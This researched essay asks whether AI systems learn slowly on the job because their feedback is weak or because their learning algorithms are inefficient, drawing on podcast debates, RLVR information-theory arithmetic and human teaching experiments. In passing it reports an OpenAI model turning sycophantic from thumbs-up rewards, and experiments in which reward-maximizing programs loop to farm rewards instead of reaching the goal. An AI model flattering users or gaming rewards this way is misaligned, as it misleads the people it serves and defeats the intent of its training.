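# Whether weak feedback or sample-inefficient learning algorithms limit AI learning on the job

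## Two explanations for why people learn from a few corrections

On-the-job learning is lasting improvement at a particular job that comes from doing it. People routinely learn this way, but AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not. After six months at a company, such a system handles the company's work much as it did on the first day, unless its developer has released a new version. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the systems get poor feedback or misinterpret the feedback they get, while others think the learning procedure extracts too little even from good feedback.

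Suppose a production company cuts hour-long interviews into short clips for social media. The editor rejects a new assistant's first clip because it opens with the host's question, and most viewers will have scrolled past by the time the guest says the surprising thing. The assistant recuts it to open on the surprising remark, does the same the next day with clips from a different interview, and is still doing it a month later. A language model given the same comment will probably recut the clip well, and may do the next few well too. But in a new session it opens with the question again, unless somebody saved the comment as a note.

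Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own production work, including one that picks clips out of transcripts. He rated the results five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve, so he kept hiring people. Models have become far stronger since then, but he still has the same complaint. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he remarked that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor".

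### How training works, and why it stops

A language model consists largely of its weights, the many numbers that control how strongly each internal unit influences the others. The weights start out random. Training means running the model on an example, measuring how far the output fell short, and slightly adjusting the weights in the direction that would have improved it.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads a very large body of text and at every point assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, the penalty is −log *p*, and training adjusts the model to raise *p*. The model therefore gets some signal at every position, even where it gave the right token a probability of only 1% among perhaps 50,000 possible tokens, as Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude,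 explained to Patel in the May 2025 podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*

A later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), supplies much less feedback. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. Training then makes the successful attempts, or rollouts, more probable. One score may have to cover thousands of tokens, and it doesn't identify which step deserved it. Researchers call the problem of working that out credit assignment. RLVR also needs some successes to reinforce. Sholto Douglas, Bricken's colleague at Anthropic, pointed out that reinforcement learning papers from around 2017 show curves that stay flat for a long time while the system learns the basics. Language models skip most of this early period because pretraining has given them a good prior, meaning what a learner already knows or assumes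 before new experience.

Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, gives two reasons for the freeze. First, new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem that researchers first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and named catastrophic forgetting. Small updates can cause it too. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports that Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the platform Baseten, told Patel that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates for one company or task. The explainer's second reason is that a model that adjusted itself after every conversation would be easy to corrupt. Malicious users could teach it racism, and well-meaning ones would gradually erode its original training.

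Freezing a model's weights is standard practice, but some experiments let them change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights adjusts some of them itself. To test this, the researchers damaged the model and had it fix the fault, a task quite different from learning an editor's taste.

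A model can still adapt within a session when its weights are frozen, because each prediction depends on the session's text, including any instructions and examples. This is called in-context learning, and it can be quick. Patel described drafting an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. After he rewrote a paragraph from scratch and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The improvement disappeared when the session ended.

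Products compensate for this gap by storing notes as text and giving them to the model again in later sessions. How far this can go is disputed. Patel compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never held the instrument. He had also watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the session summary left out the reason for it. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought much of this depended on the user's skill. He argued that if a few paragraphs of Patel's prose are enough to make a model useful, Patel should start every session with a curated set of them. He also suggested writing the reason for an optimisation into the code as a comment.

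That reply works for anything a person can put into words or illustrate with a few examples, but it is unclear whether it covers the rest of a job. Douglas also considered it an open question in 2025 whether text-based memory would be enough or the weights would have to change for each use, and noted that developers had so far explored only memory. On-the-job learning, as defined here, requires the clips to be right next month, whichever method achieves it.

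### The exchange of May 2025

Both explanations for the slowness come up within a few minutes of each other in that podcast episode. Patel first said that someone who gets stuck on a mathematics problem notices where their attempt went wrong and asks why, and that people have discovered new mathematics this way. In the open-source training methods he had looked at, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, he saw no comparable step of examining how an attempt had failed.

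Bricken and Douglas both answered that people learn from failure "only if you get feedback". Bricken recalled struggling with proofs for a long time as an undergraduate and finding out where he had gone wrong only when he talked to a teaching assistant. Patel said that at work a boss gives you "a high-level explanation of what you did wrong", and you update on it in a way that looks nothing like pretraining. Bricken answered that a job is full of "implicit dense reward signals", such as weekly meetings with a manager and encouragement to work where others can see. He also counted homework, which comes earlier and splits a hard problem into ten manageable parts. Douglas later recalled asking Patel whether he had ever worked at a job, after Patel claimed that in a normal job you hear nothing for a whole week.

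Bricken's point implies that the editor's comment on a clip is only the obvious part of the feedback the assistant gets. The assistant has also looked through the clips the company already posted, sat next to a colleague who was cutting one, and noticed which drafts the editor approved without comment. A model that receives only the editor's comment therefore gets far less feedback than the assistant does.

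But Bricken's undergraduate story also supports Patel. The student learned little for weeks without a useful signal, which was Bricken's point, but then one conversation with a teaching assistant was enough. A model in training seldom learns that much from a single explanation, and the story doesn't show whether this is because nobody gives it one or because it couldn't learn from it.

Bricken did not rest his whole case on feedback either. He noted that larger models learn from fewer demonstrations, and that a model with 2 trillion weights is small next to a brain, which he estimated has 30 to 300 trillion synapses, though he admitted he didn't know how to convert between the two. Douglas then said of AI models, "Currently, we do not have evidence that they're as sample efficient as humans." Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Douglas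 works on scaling up reinforcement learning, so his concession carries weight, but it concerns only missing evidence and doesn't establish what causes the gap.

Douglas still expected that a proper feedback loop built around Patel's podcast would make models "incredible" at whatever Patel wanted. Users lacked a way to say "no, not like that" and have the remark turned into training. He acknowledged that this is hard, because a thumbs-up can be a terrible reward, as OpenAI found when one of its models turned sycophantic. Douglas himself sometimes closes a suggestion from Claude that is 90% right and pastes in the part he wanted. If a system logged this as a rejection, training would penalize an answer that was almost perfect.

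Patel doubted that the missing piece was a product feature. In a Dwarkesh Podcast essay published shortly afterwards, he wrote that his editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience liked, without anyone building a training environment for each part of their work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for those podcasting tasks, but nobody offered it in an easy form.

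### Sorting the evidence

The feedback view holds that AI learns slowly on the job mainly because the signals it gets are poor or poorly interpreted. The algorithm view attributes the slowness mainly to a learning procedure that gets less out of the same experience than a person's does. Patel's later writing leans heavily towards the algorithm view. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he doubts that training has become much more sample efficient in recent years, and says a leading model trains on close to a million times as much language as a person meets by adulthood. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told him on the podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

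Few people rely entirely on one explanation. Greenblatt named two deficits, one for each explanation. Models are worse than people at reliably judging whether their own work went well, which deprives them of a feedback signal. They also learn less from each update. He considered both deficits to be differences of degree that are shrinking.

A rough piece of accounting helps to keep the candidates apart:

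**corrections needed ≈ information missing from the prior ÷ (information in each correction × share the learner extracts and keeps)**

Information can be measured in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose the new assistant needs 20 more bits to know what this editor wants, and each spoken comment provides 10 useful bits. These invented figures illustrate a difficulty that recurs throughout the debate.

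| Learner | Missing from the prior | In each correction | Share extracted and kept | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New assistant who hears full comments | 20 bits | 10 bits | all | 2 |
| Learner who hears only "good" or "bad" | 20 bits | 1 bit | all | 20 |
| Learner who retains a tenth of each comment | 20 bits | 10 bits | one tenth | 20 |
| Learner who has never watched an online video | 200 bits | 10 bits | all | 20 |

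A learner may need many corrections because each one carries little information, because the learner extracts little of that information, or because it keeps little of what it extracts. The first is the feedback view's explanation, and the other two are the algorithm view's. Counting corrections can't decide between the views, because any of the three problems could produce the same count. Deciding requires comparisons that vary one of these quantities while holding the other two fixed.

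Interpreting a correction could fit under either explanation. When the editor says "you start with the question", the human assistant understands a rule about all clips, but a model may take it as an instruction about one clip. We can test which explanation fits by stating the rule explicitly. If the model then learns it quickly and retains it, the problem was in the feedback or how the model interpreted it, which supports the feedback view. If the model still needs hundreds of repetitions, that supports the algorithm view.

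The accounting is a way to sort evidence, not a law. Bits from successive comments don't just add up, because the second comment may repeat the first, and how much a comment conveys depends on what the listener already knows. Learners also influence the corrections they receive. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) tie data efficiency to what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. They treat bits as a means to reward, so some aren't worth getting. One of their examples is a dialogue system that can ask a clarifying question before it advises someone on changing a light bulb. Similarly, an assistant who asks the editor "is it the length, or the opening?" learns more from the reply than one who waits for the next comment.

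Prior knowledge is a third possible explanation, separate from both views. The assistant had already watched thousands of clips, knew what boredom feels like, and knew that a boss's criticism of one piece of work usually applies to the next one too. Zvi makes the related point that employees have already had a lot of training. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and Zvi considers reasonable Claude's estimate that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work. Models also benefit from what they have already learned. When researchers report that a model improved after training on a single example, Douglas suspects that the example mostly drew out habits already present from pretraining, such as backtracking from a mistake or formatting an answer properly.

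A strong prior can thus make a sample-inefficient learning algorithm look fast. Training on enough data can also produce such a prior, and the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes AI companies as betting on roughly this approach, because training happens once, its cost is spread over billions of sessions, and only the speed of learning within a session matters to the user. But some of what a job requires isn't in any training set. A model has to learn on the job how a particular company's people and systems fit together, which mistakes keep recurring there, and what a particular editor finds dull.

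## How much information a reward, a label or a comment carries

The accounting above assumed, for illustration, that a spoken comment carried 10 bits and a bare "good" or "bad" carried 1. Information theory limits how much real feedback can carry. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit on average, and far less when the learner nearly always fails.

### Seeing the answer and hearing "wrong"

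Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If it then sees the right answer, which researchers call a label, it gains −log₂ *p* bits of information. The gain is larger for less likely answers, rising from 1 bit if the model would have given the right answer half the time to about 6.6 bits if it would have given it one time in a hundred. Pretraining also uses −log₂ *p* as its penalty.

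With a verdict, the model has to commit to an answer first, and it learns only whether that answer was right. "Right" comes with probability *p* and brings −log₂ *p* bits. "Wrong" comes with probability 1 − *p* and brings −log₂(1 − *p*) bits. Weighting each by how often it comes gives the average:

**bits per verdict = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)**

At *p* = 0.5 this is 1 bit, the same as the label. At *p* = 0.01, "right" carries 6.6 bits, but the model receives it only once in a hundred attempts on average. The other 99 times it receives "wrong", which was already very likely and carries about 0.015 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

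| Chance of a right answer | Bits from the label | Average bits from a verdict | Verdicts worth one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | about 92,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 | about 870 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 | about 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 | about 7 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, a label carries at least as much information as a verdict, because a learner who knows the right answer can always work out whether its own was right. The formulas seem to favour the verdict above *p* = 0.5 only because they compare an average with a single case, the one where the model's favourite answer proves right. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 60% chance that the editor wants the clip to open with the surprising remark, a 30% chance that she wants a joke, and a 10% chance that she wants the host's question. Hearing which one she wants gives the learner 1.3 bits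 on average, while submitting a clip that opens with the surprising remark and hearing yes or no gives it 0.97 bits. When there are only two possible answers, the label and the verdict carry the same amount of information, because "wrong" identifies the other answer.

Low success rates limit learning even more in a common form of RLVR, where the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and *p* = 0.01, all eight fail 92% of the time.

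This is why RLVR depends on a good prior. Systems that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves avoid the problem, as Douglas told Patel, because one side always wins. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a similar dependence in models with 70 to 500 million weights. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers measured each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates for the next token. All the larger gains came from models with a perplexity below 20. The smallest model didn't improve in any subject, which the researchers attribute to a weak prior producing adjustments that are hard to tell from noise. They offer the threshold of 20 as a rule only for the models and texts they tried.

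How much of a training run falls in the information-poor region is less certain. Patel argued that most of it does, assuming that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing. Some readers objected that the known scaling laws describe prediction error, which may not translate into success rates that way.

### The length of an attempt

RLVR also takes a lot of work for each verdict. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated how much in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025). He began with pretraining, where picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, which lowers the figure to about 11 bits. For a model well into pretraining, each token carries only about 3 bits of new information, because the model can predict the rest from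 the preceding text. Ord checked this against GPT-4, which he assumed had about a trillion weights and was trained on about ten trillion tokens. That many weights could store about 3 bits per training token.

In RLVR the model has to write a whole rollout to get one verdict, which carries at most one bit of information. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000, so each provided less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that a rollout would take a million tokens. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token. The rate is even lower for longer jobs. Ord quotes the technologist Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model trained to run month-long projects would progress slowly because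 it would get only one bit of learning per month.

Ord noted that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Scoring partial success could raise the amount of information per rollout, though he doubted that a finer score could give a model more than a few useful bits. He also noted that much of the information in pretraining text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

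If rewards carry so little information, a small change to a model should be able to hold all of it, and researchers can test this. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments with a method that leaves a model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. When a model with 8 billion weights learned mathematics from rewards, training 3 million extra weights was enough to match full training. The rewards in that run supplied at most 320,000 bits, one for each of 32 attempts at about 10,000 problems. When the researchers instead trained models on large sets of written examples, the smaller sets of extra weights fell behind, apparently because they had run out of room. By the same count, the rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole reinforcement learning run, which had 5.3 million attempts, supplied two-thirds of a megabyte or less.

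### The ceiling for a written comment

A written correction can carry much more. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gives a ceiling of about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. If the editor writes, "Don't open on the host's question. Start with the surprising thing the guest says," the comment is about 20 tokens long and carries at most about 340 bits.

The true figure must be far lower, because 340 bits would require every token to be as unpredictable as a random draw from the vocabulary. At Ord's 3 bits per token for ordinary text, the comment carries about 60 bits. Much of that reflects the choice of wording, since the editor could have made the same point in many ways. Some of the wording is still useful, because readers need redundancy. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* describes tests in which models needed about 20 tokens of plain language for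 each item they had to remember, and were less reliable at decoding a code about half as long.

The part of the comment that concerns clips may carry only about 10 bits, if it picks out one rule from about a thousand that the assistant considered equally likely. Approve-or-reject verdicts could supply the same 10 bits in ten drafts, but only if each draft had an even chance of approval. If the editor would approve only one draft in a hundred, it would take about 124 drafts. At five drafts a day, the comment would then save the assistant about five working weeks.

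The feedback view rests on this arithmetic, which is hard to dispute for scalar rewards (single-number scores). The arithmetic doesn't measure how many of a comment's bits a model would retain, because that depends on how developers train the model on written feedback.

### Why RLVR works better than its bit count suggests

RLVR is often much faster than the number of bits in its rewards would suggest, which alone would make it extremely slow. In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that it can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. Strong gains sometimes appear within ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

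Millidge's explanation is that pretraining and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provide information about different things. When a model is pretrained on a written solution to a problem, it is penalized for failing to predict whether the writer would put "so" or "therefore", which has no bearing on the answer. Only a few tokens decide whether the solution works, and the adjustments for all the others outweigh the adjustments for those few. A reward carries perhaps one bit, but that bit is entirely about whether the attempt succeeded. In Millidge's terms, RLVR has less information but a better ratio of signal to noise. He adds that further training on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives a signal at every token.

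Counting steps makes the puzzle look bigger than it is, however, because each step contains many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, so in ten steps it would have received 5,120 rewards, more than the number of judgments any editor gives a new assistant. RLVR can therefore learn in few training steps and still need far more feedback than a job supplies.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for the signal-to-noise account in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They took a Qwen model (an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba) with 7 billion weights and let training change only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised its score from 76% to 91%. Training on written solutions raised it to only 83% with the same 13 numbers, and needed an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to match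 reinforcement learning.

Their explanation closely resembles Millidge's. When a model attempts one problem several times, whatever helps it succeed tends to occur in the attempts that earn a reward, while irrelevant features vary at random and cancel out. A written solution doesn't mark which parts matter, so training pushes the model to store all of it. This is a serious handicap when the model has only 26 bytes to store what it learns, but it matters much less when there is plenty of room. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models generally learn more from rewards than from solutions.

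The size of the gain is also uncertain. Another comparison in the paper, using a baseline from earlier work, gives the same untrained model a score of 88% on the same test. Meta's Llama models needed updates about ten times larger than Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All their tests were in mathematics.

Twenty-six bytes is about enough for a text message of four or five words, but not for a method of solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Millidge likewise thinks that rewards work when the model is already only a few bits away from the behaviour that earns them, and that they could never teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore now often add a stage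 called mid-training, in which the model reads material resembling the later tasks so that it starts with a reasonable success rate.

Ord guessed instead that so few bits could improve a model so much because reinforcement learning trades breadth for depth in the areas it covers. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. A narrow gain might be enough for cutting clips, but it would be a problem for a job made up of many different tasks, each of which would need its own rewards.

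### Training on a single example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on one problem. Training on the best single problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one produced the same score.

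One of the most effective training examples asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The listed answer is 12.8, though the true value is closer to 12.7. Before any training, the model could already do every step except the final cube root, and it gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts. Trained on this example with 1,024 attempts per step, it reached 53.8% on MATH500 after 20 steps, 69.8% after 60 and 74.0% after 1,860.

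By then the model had received about 1.9 million verdicts, but the grader had computed them all from the same label. If a model already gives an answer 6.3% of the time, seeing that answer provides −log₂ 0.063, or about 4 bits, of information. The model can't have learned how to solve hundreds of other problems from 4 bits and the text of one question. Nearly all of the skill must have been in the weights already, and the repeated attempts brought it out.

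Douglas's reading, that such an example mostly elicits habits the model already has, fits this well. So do several further experiments by Wang and colleagues:

- When they rewarded any answer in the required format, right or wrong, the score still rose to 65.4%. The comparable run that rewarded correct answers reached 72.8%, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't depend on correctness.
- When they replaced the label with a number the model would never guess, the score still reached 64.4%. A wrong label that it could guess, 4, did more harm and left it at 57.0%.
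- When they left the weights alone and put the sail problem, with a solution the model had written itself, into the prompt of a larger Qwen model, its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. RLVR on the same problem took that model to 79.2%.

"Format" here includes whether a response reaches a final answer, as well as how it presents that answer. About 40% of the smaller model's original responses on this test ended in repetition, and many never reached a final answer. A second model, which judged the answers without regard to format, also found that far more of them were correct after training. *Tina* (2025), a project on training small reasoning models cheaply, offers a similar hypothesis that brief reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model the form that successful reasoning takes.

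But rewarding correct answers added 7.4 points beyond the format reward, and Wang and colleagues think some of this is better reasoning. Results also varied between models. A small Llama model gained only 5 points from the sail problem, though it gained even less from the full set of 1,209. Douglas doesn't think rewards are limited to eliciting old skills. He pointed out that DeepMind's Go and chess systems had gone beyond human knowledge by learning only from wins and losses, given a clean signal and enough computing.

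In single-example training, the model saw one problem but made more than a million attempts at it, and it improved at something it could already partly do. This doesn't prove that models can learn a job from one correction. An editor's own taste, for example, isn't already in the weights for a reward to bring out.

### What a founder learns from one failure

People also seem to learn much more from an experience than its outcome contains. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has started a company before. Whether that company succeeded is at most one bit of information after years of work, yet we say she has a wealth of hard-won experience. Patel argues that the entrepreneur gained nearly all of it by observing and reflecting along the way, which changed her picture of how the world works whether or not the company survived.

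During a programming task, a model in training may also read error messages, test results and dozens of files, which together contain far more than one bit. But basic RLVR gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same final score. The error messages influence what the model does next, and the score then makes those actions more or less likely. If a message contained something useful about the company's code but the attempt failed, training has no direct way to store that information.

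Supporters of the feedback view could reply that nobody turned the message into a usable training signal. Supporters of the algorithm view could say that the information did reach the model, and that a better learning procedure would have kept it. The bit count is compatible with both views because it limits only what a learner can get from the score. The founder, or a model, could learn more than that from everything that happened before the score arrived, including signals an outside observer never sees, such as her own sense of whether things were going well.

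## What people receive as feedback and how they interpret it

People seldom have to learn a job from a score alone, but if the feedback view is right, they should learn slowly when they do. Several experiments have tested this by giving similar people different feedback on the same short online game. These experiments are the best evidence for the feedback view.

### The same game with a score, a demonstration or a message

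Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had people steer a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes in ten eight-second rounds. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, according to a hidden rule that combined colour and shape. Players saw their score after each round, and some had nothing else to learn from. Others also had a partner who knew the values and could help between rounds, either by typing messages or by replaying the round while the learner watched. Some partners saw the same colours and shapes as the learner, while others saw only what each object was worth.

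| What the learner had besides the score | Average total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 |
| Messages from a teacher who saw the colours and shapes | 100 |
| Demonstrations from a teacher who saw the colours and shapes | 98 |
| Messages from a teacher who saw only the values | 59 |
| Demonstrations from a teacher who saw only the values | 105 |
| The value of every object, shown on the screen | 168 |

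The last row shows roughly what a player scores with perfect knowledge of the rule. Good teaching closed about two-fifths of the gap between learning from the score alone and knowing the rule perfectly. Individual results varied widely, but all the learners were people, so a better learning algorithm can't explain why one group averaged 100 and another 59.

Messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes didn't help learners, even though these teachers could write as much as they liked. They wrote messages such as "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1", which describes objects in a round that is already over. Teachers who saw what the learner saw could write "pink is high positive", which applies to every later round. An editor who tells a model to "do it like Tuesday's clip" when the model never saw that clip is in the same position as the teachers who couldn't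 see the colours and shapes.

Language helps most when the rule is complicated. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up with 208 pairs, in which the rules ranged from one feature (such as blue being good) to combinations like "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Afterwards the learners were asked what each of the eight kinds of object was worth. Those who had received messages knew more than those who had watched demonstrations, and their lead grew with the complexity of the rule. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. An editor's rules are often complicated. She may want clips to open on the surprising remark unless viewers need the question to understand it, and an assistant who only watched her work could easily miss the exception.

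Physical skills may be different. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* describes an experiment in which people learned to strike flakes off a stone. Those taught by speech alone did about as well as those who had no instruction, and those taught with both speech and gestures did no better than those taught with gestures alone.

Demonstrations can also contain more information than ordinary work. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, either just to do the task or to show someone else which tiles were safe. Those showing visited a greater variety of safe tiles and retraced their steps 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those just doing the task. The detours took effort but gave the learner information. A recording of an expert's normal working day, which is what a company usually has, would lack these detours. But teachers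 don't always make this effort. In the 2023 experiments by Sumers and colleagues, three-quarters of the demonstrations in the second study simply earned the highest possible score.

### Rewards as messages about what to do

Even when feedback is only a reward, a learner can get more information from it than its size by treating it as a message. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house and stay off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido understands the biscuits as "yes, that way", he ends up in the house. If he just wants as many biscuits as possible, he should walk back and forth along the path for ever, collecting one each time he turns towards the house.

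To find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach, the researchers asked 39 participants to respond to single steps by virtual dogs, on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The responses of 36 participants contained at least one loop that a treat-maximizing dog could repeat to keep collecting treats. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned the dog 1.20 points on average, more than the largest single reward of 1 point.

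The participants might have corrected this if they had seen a dog exploit it. So in a later experiment Ho and colleagues had 180 people train learning programs, which appeared on the screen as dogs, for ten game days. Some of the programs tried to maximize their rewards, and others treated each reward as evidence about what the teacher wanted. People taught every type of program to stay on the path, but only the programs that treated rewards as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The others went round collecting rewards, and their teachers didn't reduce the rewards in response.

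In simulations, the reward-maximizing programs learned the task from an artificial teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and mild punishments for going backwards or into the garden. They failed with people because people gave a different kind of signal from the one the programs were built to use.

In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people respond to a punishment by interpreting it, and that they expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a painful one. A few words can change how people interpret what they see. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes research in which children saw someone perform a task with unnecessary steps. They copied these steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing "this is how she always does it".

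Basic RLVR, by contrast, treats a score as a quantity to increase. This is reasonable when a program computes the score, because nobody meant anything more by it. It is riskier when a person gives the score, which is one reason user ratings are easy to misread.

### How one remark becomes a rule

When the editor says only "you start with the question", the assistant hears a rule about all clips, though the words merely describe one. Cognitive scientists have a standard model of how people do this, called the Rational Speech Acts framework. The listener considers what the speaker might want, works out what she would probably have said in each case, and favours the wishes that best explain what she did say. In symbols:

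**P(wish | remark) ∝ P(remark | wish) × P(wish)**

P(wish) is how likely the assistant thought each wish was beforehand. P(remark | wish) is how likely the editor would be to choose these words if that were her wish. The sign ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled so that they add up to 100%. With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

| What the editor might want | Likelihood beforehand | Chance she would say this | Product | Likelihood afterwards |
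|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clip should open on the question | 30% | 60% | 0.180 | 78% |
| This particular question is dull | 50% | 10% | 0.050 | 22% |
| The clip is too long | 20% | 1% | 0.002 | under 1% |

The assistant at first thought a problem with this one clip was more likely. The editor's remark changes that because, if only one question had bored her, she would probably have said "that question drags" instead.

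The assistant must also decide how far the remark reaches. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, model this by assuming that a helpful speaker thinks about how many decisions the listener will make. If the listener will make *H* decisions, including the present one, then the value of a remark is:

**(1/*H*) × help with this decision + (1 − 1/*H*) × average help with later ones**

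For a freelancer who will cut only one clip, *H* is 1, and the most useful thing an editor can say is "remove the first ten seconds". For an assistant who will cut a hundred clips, later clips make up 99% of the value, so it is more useful to explain what is wrong with the opening. The listener can therefore infer that an editor who describes a problem when she could have ordered a fix is probably thinking about future clips too.

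To test the model, Sumers and colleagues had 99 people act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. The guides chose from menus of instructions ("take the spotted red one") and descriptions ("spots are worth one point"), and gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for those who would go on to other patches, much as the model predicts. The researchers then gave the advice to different programs. A program that took it literally earned an average of 0.79 points per later choice. One that also inferred the guide's reasons, and how far ahead the guide was thinking, earned 0.94. Most of the gain came from instructions, because a program that takes "take the spotted red one" literally learns nothing about other mushrooms.

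*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied teachers who could type freely, as real teachers can, instead of choosing from a menu. It collected 1,040 messages from 104 pairs playing a version of the robot game. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptions such as "the light-blue squares are high valued" in 34%, and statements of what the learner should have done in 6%. Teachers tended to describe first and switch to praise once the learner was improving. A learner gets little information from "good job" as a first message, but after an explanation it confirms that the learner understood.

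The researchers then replayed these messages to simple learning programs. A program that counted only explicit praise and criticism earned 30.6% of the highest possible score. Another program also treated anything the teacher named without comment as good, and anything the teacher left out as probably unimportant. It earned 38.2% from the same messages. When new teachers taught it live, it earned 42.8%, close to the human learners' 44.3%.

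The program's learning procedure was little more than linear regression, a method for fitting straight lines to data, yet it learned almost as fast as people did once it interpreted the messages well. This strongly supports the feedback view. But the researchers had given the program every concept it would need by telling it in advance which colours and shapes existed and which words referred to them, and nobody can write such a list for a job like editing.

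Live teaching also helped each program more as the rounds went on, presumably because teachers could respond to its latest mistakes. The feedback in a stored data set, which addresses other learners' mistakes, was less useful.

### When experience doesn't help

These experiments lasted only about ten rounds, but people can also spend years at a job without improving, for example at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives and other professionals were right 55.5% of the time. Students and other members of the public were right 54.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. More experienced judges weren't reliably more accurate.

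Poor feedback is a common explanation for why detectives don't get much better at spotting lies with experience. A detective who wrongly believes a suspect usually never finds out, so thousands of interviews may provide only a few corrections. If the learning algorithm were all that mattered, a human brain and plenty of experience should be enough. Feedback may not be the whole explanation, though, because most lies may show too few outward signs for anyone to learn to spot them. The example also suggests only that people need good feedback, and a model might need something more.

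### The learner driver

Other people, like Patel's editors, improve with hardly any outside feedback. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his November 2025 interview with Sutskever, Patel raised the case of a teenager learning to drive. Nobody scores the teenager on each manoeuvre. Sutskever answered that the teenager has a value function.

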